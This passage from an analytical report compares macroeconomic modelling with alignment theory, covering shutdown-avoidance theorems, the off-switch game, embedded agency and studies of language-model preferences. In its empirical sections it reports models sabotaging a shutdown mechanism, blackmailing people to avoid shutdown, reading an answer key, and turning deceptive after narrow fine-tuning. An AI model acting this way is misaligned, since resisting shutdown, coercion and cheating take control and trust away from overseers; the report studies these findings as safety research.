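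Several extensions relax the assumption of optimality. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), covers policies that are slightly worse than optimal. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli then generalized the argument to any "retargetable" process, which roughly means that changing the rewards can redirect it to a different outcome. In the four-outcome example, an agent that always picks the second-best outcome, or always picks the worst, also avoids shutdown in 18 of the 24 rearrangements. The result therefore comes from counting rearrangements and hardly depends on how well the agent optimizes.

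The extension therefore applies more widely, but it still describes a collection of agents with different goals. In an online discussion, Elstner accepts that Turner's theorems don't prove that one particular agent will probably seek power, but considers work by the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna more direct. In 2023, she and János Kramár assumed that training leaves an agent with some goal compatible with the rewards it received. They proved that, given some further simplifications, such an agent would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. This result is closer to the question that matters, but the proof assumes that the system has learned a goal, and it also needs an assumption about which compatible goals are likely.

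### From open options to control over people

An agent that avoids shutdown doesn't necessarily threaten anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies for very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they don't yet formally understand when this would happen. Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: power would help an agent with most goals, the agent will seek power, and it will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He gives the example that money would help him with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

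In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the argument under conditions that ought to favour it. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws her desires at random from all possible desires. Almost any choice would be rational given some desires. If Sia only wants to bring someone milk as soon as possible, for example, gathering resources first would delay her. Gallow finds that, across all possible desires, Sia is more likely to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or power.

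Gallow's third bias matches the four-outcome example, where staying on keeps more choices open. But survival and open options don't always go together, and disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with. The second bias is also in dispute. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

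Thorstad and Gallow show that the theorems fall well short of proving that catastrophe is the default outcome, but neither shows that capable AI will be safe. Thorstad offers some reassurance, including a conversation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o refused to consider giving people tumours to cure cancer faster. But a system that gives the right answer in conversation may still act differently when carrying out a task.

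### When a robot would let people switch it off

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions under which an agent would allow people to stop it. A robot has a plan worth U to a human, and switching the robot off is worth 0. The robot wants what is best for her but doesn't know U. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the human can let the plan go ahead or press the switch.

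Suppose U is either +10 or −10. The table shows the expected value of acting and of waiting, depending on how sure the robot is and how often the human makes the wrong choice.

| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait, human never errs | Wait, human errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The unsure robot does better by waiting, even for a human who sometimes errs. The robot that is 95% sure waits only for the more reliable human. With these payoffs, waiting beats acting whenever the human's error rate is lower than the probability the robot assigns to the plan being bad. A robot that is certain the plan is good gains nothing by waiting, and does worse if the human ever errs.

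Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors prove a more general version. If the human is perfectly rational and the robot gives some probability to both good and bad values of U, waiting is strictly best. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²,

gain from waiting = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × P(correction)

where responsiveness measures how much more willing the human becomes to allow the plan as U rises, and P(correction) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Deference therefore requires both doubt in the robot and good judgement in the human. The paper's example of a case with neither is a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool. The car knows what to do and the passenger doesn't, so it shouldn't offer the passenger a big red switch.

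Designers can't solve the problem just by making robots very uncertain, because a robot that is too uncertain chooses badly. In the paper's simulations, too much uncertainty does more harm when the robot has more actions to choose from.

Later work changes the details more than the main lesson. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original paper's assumptions about bell curves and human error typically unrealistic, and works out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) lets a human with limited rationality send messages about her preferences. It again finds that the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

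The game assumes that the robot already wants what the human wants, which is a large part of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve. The robot's reason for deferring also weakens as it learns. A household robot that has watched its owner for ten years might be 99% sure of its plans. With the payoffs in the table, it would let her keep the switch only if she erred less than one time in a hundred. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention as another limitation that the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

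### Agents inside the world

All these models separate the agent from its environment. Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees only the screen and affects only the controller. A real AI runs on a computer inside the world it is trying to change, which they call embedded agency. They list four features of an embedded agent that the usual models leave out:

- It has no sharply defined channels for input and output.
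- It is smaller than its environment, so it can't hold a complete model of it.
- It can reason about itself and improve itself.
- It consists of the same kind of parts as everything else.

These omissions affect even trivial decisions. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and knows its own program well enough to predict that it will take the $5. To evaluate taking the $10, it has to condition on an event with probability zero, and the usual formula for conditional probability becomes 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant also describe an agent that searches for proofs about the results of its actions. With enough time, it proves that taking the $10 would yield nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof is valid because any statement of the form "if the agent takes the $10, then …" is true in logic when the agent doesn't take the $10.

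Separation also complicates arguments about shutdown. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI assumes nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. It can predict that its rewards will stop, but it can't represent someone reprogramming it. Reprogramming is one of the things alignment researchers most want a real AI to accept.

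Wyeth and Hutter examine a variant that predicts its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. In a world that returns each action as the next reward, the variant can fail to learn even this rule if an adversary chooses the actions. A standard adjustment to its probabilities solves the problem for every deterministic world. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent's own choices would ever produce the action sequences that cause this failure. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also treats the agent as part of the universe it predicts, to study several agents that learn about one another.

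Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of another version, "reflective AIXI", which can reason about agents as powerful as itself. A computer could in principle approximate it. But it still assumes unlimited computation, so it isn't clear how it would treat opportunities to make itself more intelligent.

Other researchers have studied reasoning with limited computation directly. Levine describes "logical induction", in which an agent assigns prices to mathematical statements it hasn't proved or disproved. The prices count as reasonable if no trader with limited computing time and limited risk can make unlimited profits from them. This criterion resembles Muth's argument that opportunities to profit from better forecasts shouldn't last, but it includes the traders' limits in the definition.

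### Models of failure and models of success

Wyeth's essay distinguishes two uses of agent theory. In implementation, researchers develop a theory they hope to turn into a working AI. In modelling, they use an abstract agent to predict what real ones will do, without expecting anyone to build it. Wyeth mostly does modelling, and is fairly comfortable using ideal models to predict why alignment plans won't work. He thinks it is harder to conclude that a plan will work, because the model has to remain accurate as AI becomes vastly more intelligent, and a powerful optimizer may exploit any small error in the plan.

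A commenter on the essay divides the range between the two uses into four steps:

1. Researchers prove theorems about the exact code that will run.
2. They prove theorems about an impractical algorithm that closely resembles the code.
3. The ideal algorithm only inspired the code, which relies heavily on shortcuts.
4. The ideal model is something like AIXI and bears little direct resemblance to the code.

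The commenter wants safety arguments to be as close to the first step as possible, while Wyeth thinks it's unrealistic to expect better than the third or fourth.

Wyeth's asymmetry is sensible, because one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. AIXI is a counterexample to the claim that any agent will behave well as long as people reward good behaviour. But most developers make narrower claims. If a lab says its reward scheme will work on next year's model, an agent with infinite computing power doesn't refute that, because the claim doesn't cover such agents. An ideal model can show how a plan might fail, but we need evidence about the actual system to tell whether it will.

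By the same reasoning, the off-switch game needs more scrutiny than the other two results, since it describes how a plan could succeed. A robot that calculates correctly and cares about the right person will defer under certain conditions, but one that misjudges its own uncertainty might not. The theorem does not establish how large that error can be before the robot stops deferring.

### The limit of growing intelligence

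Wyeth defends AIXI-like models by arguing that they have already "taken the limit" of increasing intelligence. He thinks an agent with uncertainty but unlimited computation is a roughly appropriate model for an AI much smarter than anything it has to deal with. Present systems may be far from that limit, but researchers are trying to make them better at learning and planning, so the ideal might be a better guide to future systems than today's systems are. Similarly, Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalize because reinforcement learning aims to bring learned policies closer to the optimum.

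The argument is reasonable for abilities but weaker for goals. An AI that is better at chess plays more like a perfect player, and we can predict that it will win without knowing its moves. But a system can become better at planning without coming to care more about reward. If training has given it some other goal, greater intelligence should bring it closer to the best policy for that goal. AIXI's goal is fixed by its formula, so we can't use the model to predict what a trained system would want at the limit. Wyeth acknowledges a related gap, which is that these models leave out the conditions from which an AI's intelligence starts to grow.

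Even when a limit is the right one, researchers need to know how close a system must be to it before its behaviour resembles the ideal. Turner and colleagues prove their shutdown result for agents that care only about average reward over an unlimited future. They leave the corresponding result for agents that are merely very patient to later work. The keyboard calculation gives different answers for agents that plan ten days ahead and agents that plan 1,000 days ahead. For theorems about ideal agents, Friedman's list of the circumstances in which a theory works would have to include how far ahead a system plans, whether it is still learning from reward, and what goals its training has given it.

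## Do trained AI systems behave like the idealized agents?

Most tests of this question use language models, which are trained first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. An expected-utility maximizer's choices fit a single ranking, and it acts on that ranking wherever it can. Both properties are fairly easy to check, because a researcher can give a model thousands of choices in an afternoon. By late 2026, researchers had found that recent models' choices mostly fit a single ranking, with many small inconsistencies. They had much less evidence that models pursue such a ranking as a goal while doing other work.

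### Choices between two outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put together 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed these to 23 language models two at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked in both orders, since a model may favour an option for its position. Then they fitted a utility to each outcome, letting it vary randomly around an average:

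P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ is the bell-curve function that turns the gap into a probability. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time.

These utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. For the largest models, cyclic preferences like the taxi passenger's appeared in less than 1% of sampled triples, compared with the 25% expected from answering by coin toss. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, at the average utility of its outcomes, as the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem requires.

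These choices are clearly not arbitrary, but the method can't detect a preferential gap, because a model that doesn't rank Thornley's egg against his album still has to answer "A" or "B". Hadfield and Koh (2025) also point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that language models have been trained on economics textbooks. A model may therefore answer as a rational agent would without having stable preferences of its own. Some tests even supply the preferences. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) checks the continuity and independence axioms by telling the model to maximize money, so passing shows that the model can follow this instruction.

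Later tests that go beyond simple pairs find more violations. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026) gave each of five models 12 sets of moral dilemmas that varied in severity and order of presentation. In 36 of the 60 cases, the model's choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles. The model also chose decisively in only eight of those 36, picking the same side at least nine times in ten. GPT-5.2 did best, and its choices fitted a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets.

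*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (July 2026) reports transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1, the maximum, but the same models violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that adding a third option can change how a model chooses between the other two. Someone who prefers tea to coffee shouldn't switch to coffee because the café also sells juice. Models that look consistent when comparing two options may therefore be less consistent when choosing among more, as working agents usually do.

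Models' numerical answers about preferences are also hard to reconcile with each other. If a person would pay $50 for a lamp and $30 for a clock, then exchanging the clock for the lamp should be worth $20 to them. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models for figures like these and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarize them. But the models were estimating another person's preferences, so the result is mainly a warning to developers who use such estimates to decide what a customer wants.

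### Seven rungs on a ladder

Researchers disagree about whether preference coherence keeps growing as models become more capable. The newer of two large tests supports Mazeika and colleagues' view that it does. In August 2026, *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues) compared 20 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, and found that preference cycles became rarer as capability rose. The other test, from June, was stricter and found no steady rise in coherence.

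For that test, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had a language model write three worse and three better versions of each (*Incoherent Values?*, 2026). They discarded flawed sets, which left 100 ladders of seven rungs, each running from worst to best. The model being tested then chose between every rung and the same 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model with coherent preferences should choose each rung at least as often as the one below it. A curve plots how often the model chose each rung. One that runs 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90% passes, but it would fail if the fifth figure were 48%, because that is lower than the fourth. The table shows the percentage of curves that passed.

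| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |

Reasoning before answering helped every version of GPT-5.4, and the smallest version with reasoning beat the largest without it. Size mattered less, since the middle version did best both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, scored 60% without reasoning, slightly higher than the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. But GLM-4.5 did worse when it reasoned.

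When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they picked the higher, better one 97% of the time on average. They were less consistent when they compared the rungs with something else. In the worst case, a model prefers rung 4 to some statement, that statement to rung 5, and rung 5 to rung 4, so its preferences are circular.

Many of the failures could be milder than that. If a model chooses rung 4 over the statement 90% of the time and rung 5 only 85% of the time, the curve fails, even though the model clearly prefers both rungs to the statement. On average, a curve that moves in only one direction accounted for about 93% of the variation in the models' choices. Small reversals like this probably explain why cycles can be rare in one test and broken curves common in another. Ajayi and colleagues are right that the models fall well short of exact coherence, but someone who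 only wants to predict most of a model's choices could still use a fitted utility function.

The scores also need careful interpretation because a flat curve counts as coherent. A model that rejects the ladder's outcome every time, however good the outcome gets, scores seven zeros. Opus 4.6 had the highest score and notably flat curves. With reasoning, its choices followed the rungs reliably in only 58% of comparisons, compared with an average of 77% across the models. Some of its lead may therefore come from choices that didn't change as the outcome improved.

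Ajayi and colleagues also report that coherence varies by subject. With reasoning, 89% of curves passed for outcomes about life and species, but only 39% passed for personal freedom. They suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. That is plausible, but only four ladders covered life and species and three covered personal freedom, so a few badly written rungs could also produce the gap.

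It isn't clear how far these results extend to stronger systems. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 are no longer the best models available, and GPT-5.4 was the only one tested with reasoning in several sizes. If reasoning makes choices more coherent, models that reason more may behave more like the idealized agents, even if size alone has little effect.

### From ranking to motivation

An expected-utility maximizer would also work to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. As an initial test, Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many paintings to choose from, but an exact maximizer would always name that option.

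Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for preferences in models' effort instead of their words. They first fitted utilities for seven models, which predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked high in one version of the task and low in the other. Three other language models judged the entries without knowing which version each came from.

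| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference, although the models could clearly write better when urged to. This is good evidence against treating a fitted utility function as a set of goals. A model might have ignored the prize because it doubted that the sponsor existed. But models wrote worse entries when winning would support a harmful cause (last row), so the stated consequences sometimes mattered. That effect may come from training to refuse harmful requests. The experiment also covered single pieces of writing, mostly by mid-sized models, so it can't rule out goals that appear only in longer work.

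Models show preferences about the work itself. Wang and colleagues had models choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose. The models picked shorter versions more often when a task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The study's estimates imply that a model would choose the more comfortable of two otherwise similar questions about 86% of the time. Wang and colleagues think that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences, which makes them harder to foresee. A preference for pleasant questions could make an assistant less useful, but it is very different from a plan for the wider world.

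An agent at work also sees something different from a test question. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives the example of asking a model whether it would secretly copy itself before its company replaces it. A real agent would have to infer that it was being replaced from an email about a new version, among messages about lunch and a fire-safety policy. It would also have software tools instead of two answers to choose from. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider it an open question whether a model's answers predict what an agent built on it will do, and their doubts seem justified, especially given Zhou and Ackerman's result.

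Some experiments with simulated tasks have produced behaviour that looks much more like that of the agents in the theorems about shutdown. Hadfield and Koh cite two in which a model did something that an agent wanting to finish its task could also do. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for switching it off, and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people who it believed were trying to shut it down.

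However, a fixed goal doesn't fully explain such behaviour. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers strengthened a model's internal pattern associated with desperation. The model's rate of blackmail rose from 22% to 72%, although neither its goals nor the facts of its situation had changed. In the paper's own experiment, merely rejecting Gemma 3 27B's answers made the model more likely to break rules, such as by reading an answer key. A mood that changes neither beliefs nor utilities should not affect what an expected-utility maximizer does. Theorems about maximizers would therefore miss the danger that a mood can make a model with acceptable goals behave badly.

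### Is a failing AI a "hot mess"?

Preference coherence concerns whether choices fit together. A separate line of research asks whether a model's mistakes repeat. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, run the same model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result lies from the target, and variance is how much results differ from run to run. Error-incoherence is the share that varies:

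error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose an AI should set a room to 20 degrees, and we run it twice.

| Temperatures set | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23, 23 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 21, 25 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| 17, 23 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 19.9, 20.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues asked whether capable AI will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal, as in the first row, or by acting erratically, as in the third. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs of each. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities.

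The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that varied from run to run. Harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held among runs on the same question. When Hägele and colleagues split each question's runs at the median length, the longer runs had higher error-incoherence, with about the same accuracy.

The effect of model size was less clear. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their error-incoherence fell on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. The team also trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

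Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody intended. A critic replied in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the measure can't support this conclusion. It counts a rock as perfectly "coherent" because a rock does the same thing every time. It counts an AI with tiny errors as highly "incoherent" if those errors are almost entirely variance, as in the last row of the table, even though such an AI isn't erratic in the ordinary sense and could pursue a dangerous goal extremely well if it had one.

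The critic also objected that in most of the experiments, error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. In the imitation task, the small models' bias came from a lack of skill, so it is not evidence about whether a skilled system would have bad intentions. These objections are sound. The tasks have known right answers, so a system that hid its aims and answered correctly would register no error.

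One of the paper's authors agreed with some of this in the comments, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name, and accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, particularly of superintelligent systems. In its online summary, the research team now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. The team still offers the results as evidence for the industrial-accident view, but says the method can reveal little about hidden or open-ended goals.

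Hägele and colleagues also argued on theoretical grounds that among all systems of the same general kind as a language model, those that optimize a fixed objective are vanishingly rare. The critic, using a reply from the model Claude Opus 4.5, answered that systems that produce grammatical English are vanishingly rare too. The objection, like Thorstad's to counting reward functions, is that training doesn't pick a system at random.

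The finding about long tasks still holds despite the criticism, and it matters in practice because users can reduce errors that differ from run to run by averaging several attempts. Hägele and colleagues found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, as statistics predicts, while bias did not change. Averaging works for an exam question, but an agent that has deleted a company's files usually can't start again.

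### Teaching a model to maximize

Developers don't have to wait for expected-utility behaviour to emerge, because they can train for it. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, published in October, did so for decisions with two options. In one example, a college can offer support to a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000. The college should act if the probability of a dropout is at least

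100 / (100 + 1,000) = 9.1%

Yamin and colleagues asked six small models for the probability, once from the evidence alone and again with the costs and the decision added. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. The models also changed their probabilities when the costs and the decision were added, although the evidence was the same. The researchers then trained each model to keep its original probability and choose the action that followed from it.

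Training reduced both faults. For five of the six models, decision errors were almost as low in fields the model had not trained on as in those it had. But errors were much higher when the costs came in an unfamiliar form, such as a bet or an insurance policy. When they answered directly, trained models still chose wrongly in 16–43% of the least familiar cases. Three models trained to write out the calculation did worse on such cases than they had before training, when the researchers only asked them to reason step by step.

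Practice therefore made these small models act more like idealized agents, as it does for Friedman's billiard player, but mostly in situations that resembled the practice. Yamin and colleagues note that earlier tests found frontier models fairly coherent, so larger systems may need less of this training or generalize better from it. The experiment doesn't settle that. It also doesn't show what a model would do with goals of its own, because the researchers supplied all the costs.

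In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes a more general method that doesn't require knowing the right answers. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain. If it buys a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for $0.60, and one that pays $1 if it doesn't for $0.50, it spends $1.10 and gets back $1 whatever the weather. A developer could calculate the largest sure loss of this kind and train the model to reduce it, with similar penalties for inconsistent choices. Andrews reports that other researchers have already built such bets, and money pumps, against existing models.

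Andrews also warns that a model could pass every test of this kind and still have terrible beliefs and goals. Training for coherence would therefore make theorems about maximizers describe AI systems more accurately without making the systems any safer. Developers who train towards the ideal of expected utility could make it a better description of their systems, whereas investors in 1987 made the portfolio model less accurate by acting on it.

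## Where does the comparison hold, and where does it fail?

Few writers have compared macroeconomics and alignment theory directly, so the comparison here is mostly this report's own. The two fields share several weaknesses, but a mistaken model does a different kind of damage in each, and alignment researchers can run experiments that economists can't.

### The missing mechanism

The standard DSGE models left out finance, and most theorems about ideal agents leave out training, which largely determines what a real AI system does. In both fields, the missing part was hard to model. Linear methods couldn't represent a chain of bankruptcies, and nobody can yet calculate which goals a large neural network will learn from its training data.

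*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that after release, a model's answers can change what users believe and do, which changes the data for later training. The usual formalisms leave out this feedback, much as the 1987 portfolio model left out the effect of its users' own sales.

The comparison is limited because economists in 2008 could have used a published model of financial frictions, whereas alignment theorists have no comparable model of how training produces goals. They therefore can't fix the omission by switching to a better existing model.

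### Tests in mild conditions

Forecasts from the calm years before 2007 couldn't distinguish a good model of inflation from a crude one. Ordinary tests of AI systems have a similar weakness. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) explains that two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and therefore behave differently on new inputs. It concludes that standard testing can't provide assurance that a widely used, generally intelligent system is safe.

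Suppose one AI bookkeeper reports every error it finds, while another reports only errors that an auditor would catch. If the auditor checks every entry during testing, the two produce identical reports, which differ only once the auditor gets too busy to check everything.

Economists could not stage a banking panic to test competing models, but AI researchers can simulate a shutdown or a careless auditor whenever they like. This is an advantage as long as the simulation includes whatever would make a system behave differently in a real situation.

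### Convenient assumptions

Many DSGE models assume that only a randomly chosen set of firms can change their prices each quarter. Noah Smith, in *The Lucas critique and hard money* (2012), agrees with the central banker Charles Plosser that this assumption fails the Lucas critique. Firms facing 20% inflation would be unlikely to wait to be chosen before raising their prices. Modellers keep the assumption because realistic price-setting is very hard to fit into the models. Alignment theorists assume unlimited computation for much the same reason.

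A convenient assumption does little harm if the conclusions hold without it. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) checks this for an assumption that computer scientists had borrowed from economics. The assumption is that people facing an automated decision, such as a bank's rule for granting loans, know the rule and respond to it perfectly. The paper cites the Lucas critique as its precedent and comes closest to drawing the comparison made in this report.

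Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a credit score of at least 620, a loan is worth 30 to each applicant, and raising a score costs 1 per point. Everyone between 590 and 619 then moves to exactly 620, and nobody else moves, so the data should show a spike at 620 and a gap just below it. But in a set of American credit scores from 2003, when 620 was a common cutoff, the distribution looks continuous. Restaurant ratings on Yelp, which the site rounds to the nearest half star, show no significant jump at the rounding points either.

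The theory's conclusions are also sensitive to small changes in its assumptions. A bank that keeps refitting its rule to new data hopes to reach a stable rule, meaning one that performs best on the applicant data that results from using it. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that no desirable stable rule exists if any fraction of applicants, however small, doesn't respond strategically. Stable rules do exist if each applicant instead responds to a slightly misjudged cutoff.

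Theorems about ideal agents need the same kind of check. Turner and Tadepalli's extension provides one for the shutdown result, but the off-switch game still has none for robots that misjudge their own uncertainty.

### "As if" in markets and in training

Friedman argued that bankruptcy makes firms behave as if they maximized profits. Alignment theorists often assume that training makes AI systems behave as if they maximized reward. An example from Jagadeesan and colleagues suggests where such arguments work. Scores on New York high-school exams used to jump at the pass mark, because teachers knew the mark and adjusted scores while grading. After reforms in 2012 largely stopped this, the jumps disappeared, though students presumably wanted to pass as much as ever. The ideal model fitted the teachers, because they knew the pass mark and controlled the scores, but it didn't fit the students.

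Training is more direct than bankruptcy because it corrects a system over and over, while a wasteful firm may survive for decades. It still falls short of the ideal. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, split the shortfall into three parts:

shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimization error

A trained system almost certainly doesn't satisfy its objective exactly, because three kinds of error are all above zero in practice. Approximation error arises because a network of limited size can't represent the best possible rule, estimation error because the training data differ from the world, and optimization error because training stops before it finds the best network.

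By itself this proves little, since a system could miss its objective only slightly. Estimation error is the most worrying part because it changes what the system learns to do. One vision model learned to associate insects with the foliage behind them, so it could fail on an insect against an unusual background, and more training on the same photographs wouldn't help. Bankruptcy at least happens in the market where the firm operates, but training may never include the situations that matter most.

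### Models that warn and models that reassure

The standard equilibrium models implied that the economy would recover from shocks by itself. Most well-known models in alignment theory imply danger, so a wrong alignment model has different consequences from a wrong equilibrium model.

| What the model implies | If the model is right | If the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No special danger, so people take no precautions | They save the cost of precautions | Disaster finds them unprepared |
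| Danger, so people take precautions | They avoid disaster, if the precautions work | They pay for precautions they didn't need |

Suppose a disaster would do 200 times as much harm as the precautions against it, and the precautions always work. They are worth taking if the chance of disaster is above 0.5%. It can therefore make sense to act on a warning that is probably wrong, but skipping precautions because a model is reassuring makes sense only if the model is almost certainly right. This is a good reason not to dismiss alignment theory merely because its agents are unrealistic.

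But the argument depends on how well the precautions work and how much harm they do. If they prevent only one disaster in ten, the threshold rises to 5%. If the model is wrong about the danger, they may prevent none. A laboratory that guards only against agents that calculate how to seize their reward could miss an AI model that breaks rules in something like desperation. The loss from precautions can also be far greater than 1, for example if they delay useful medicines by years. And the argument would also justify almost any sufficiently frightening model, which is much the same problem economists found with worst-case rules.

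False warnings are also harder to detect. The 2008 crisis exposed what the equilibrium models lacked, but if AI developers take precautions and no disaster follows, nobody learns whether the precautions were necessary.

Some alignment models, such as the off-switch game and the FairBot theorem, give reassuring results. Anyone who relies on such results when deciding to release a system is in the same position as a central banker who relied on reassuring macroeconomic models before 2008.

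### The Lucas critique for AI

We can write an AI system's behaviour in the same form as Lucas's equations:

behaviour = F(situation, θ)

where θ now stands for everything training has put into the system. Researchers who test a model learn about F for one value of θ. If developers then change the training, θ changes, and the regularities may disappear.

One experiment shows that such a change can spread well beyond the task being trained, so a developer can't safely assume that training on code will change only coding. Researchers trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. According to the abstract reprinted in Bruce Schneier's *"Emergent Misalignment" in LLMs*, the models then responded to requests unrelated to code by giving malicious advice, acting deceptively and asserting that AI should enslave humans. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct,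 though all the models sometimes behaved well.

Economists responded to the Lucas critique by basing their models on people's preferences, which they assumed would stay the same when policy changed. Smith doubts this assumption in *Why bother with microfoundations* (2012), since policies might change people's willingness to take risks. The assumption is much worse for AI, because developers use training precisely to change what a system prefers. A theory that still holds when training changes would have to start from the learning process.

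*General Social Agents* (2025), which uses language models to simulate people in economic experiments, suggests that such agents are less vulnerable to the critique because they can read a new policy and reason about its implications. That may help when the situation changes, as with a new tax, but not when further training changes θ, because the result is a different model.

The other way is to collect data in which the policy varies. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) considers whether a neural network could learn how people react to regulation from the many policy changes in past data. AI developers are better placed to try this than regulators because they can create the variation by training many versions of a model. Predictions for a training method unlike any in the sample would still be risky.

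### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in a discussion of monetary policy, that patterns in past data tend to break down once someone tries to use them for control. The popular version says that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, treat this and the Lucas critique as closely related, and note that both began as specific claims that people later stretched. They distinguish four ways in which a measure can fail:

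| Kind | What goes wrong | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for luck | The best of 100 models on a safety test is partly the luckiest |
| Extremal | The measure was good only in the range people had observed | Polite answers please users until politeness becomes flattery |
| Causal | Changing the measure doesn't change what it measured | A model learns to say "I may be wrong" without becoming more honest |
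| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the measure | A supplier tunes its model to pass a customer's published test |

Demski and Garrabrant find extremal Goodhart especially frightening because behaviour may change sharply with little or no warning. Linear economic models had the same weakness away from normal conditions.

The law doesn't mean that optimizing a measure always does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write

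score = true value + error

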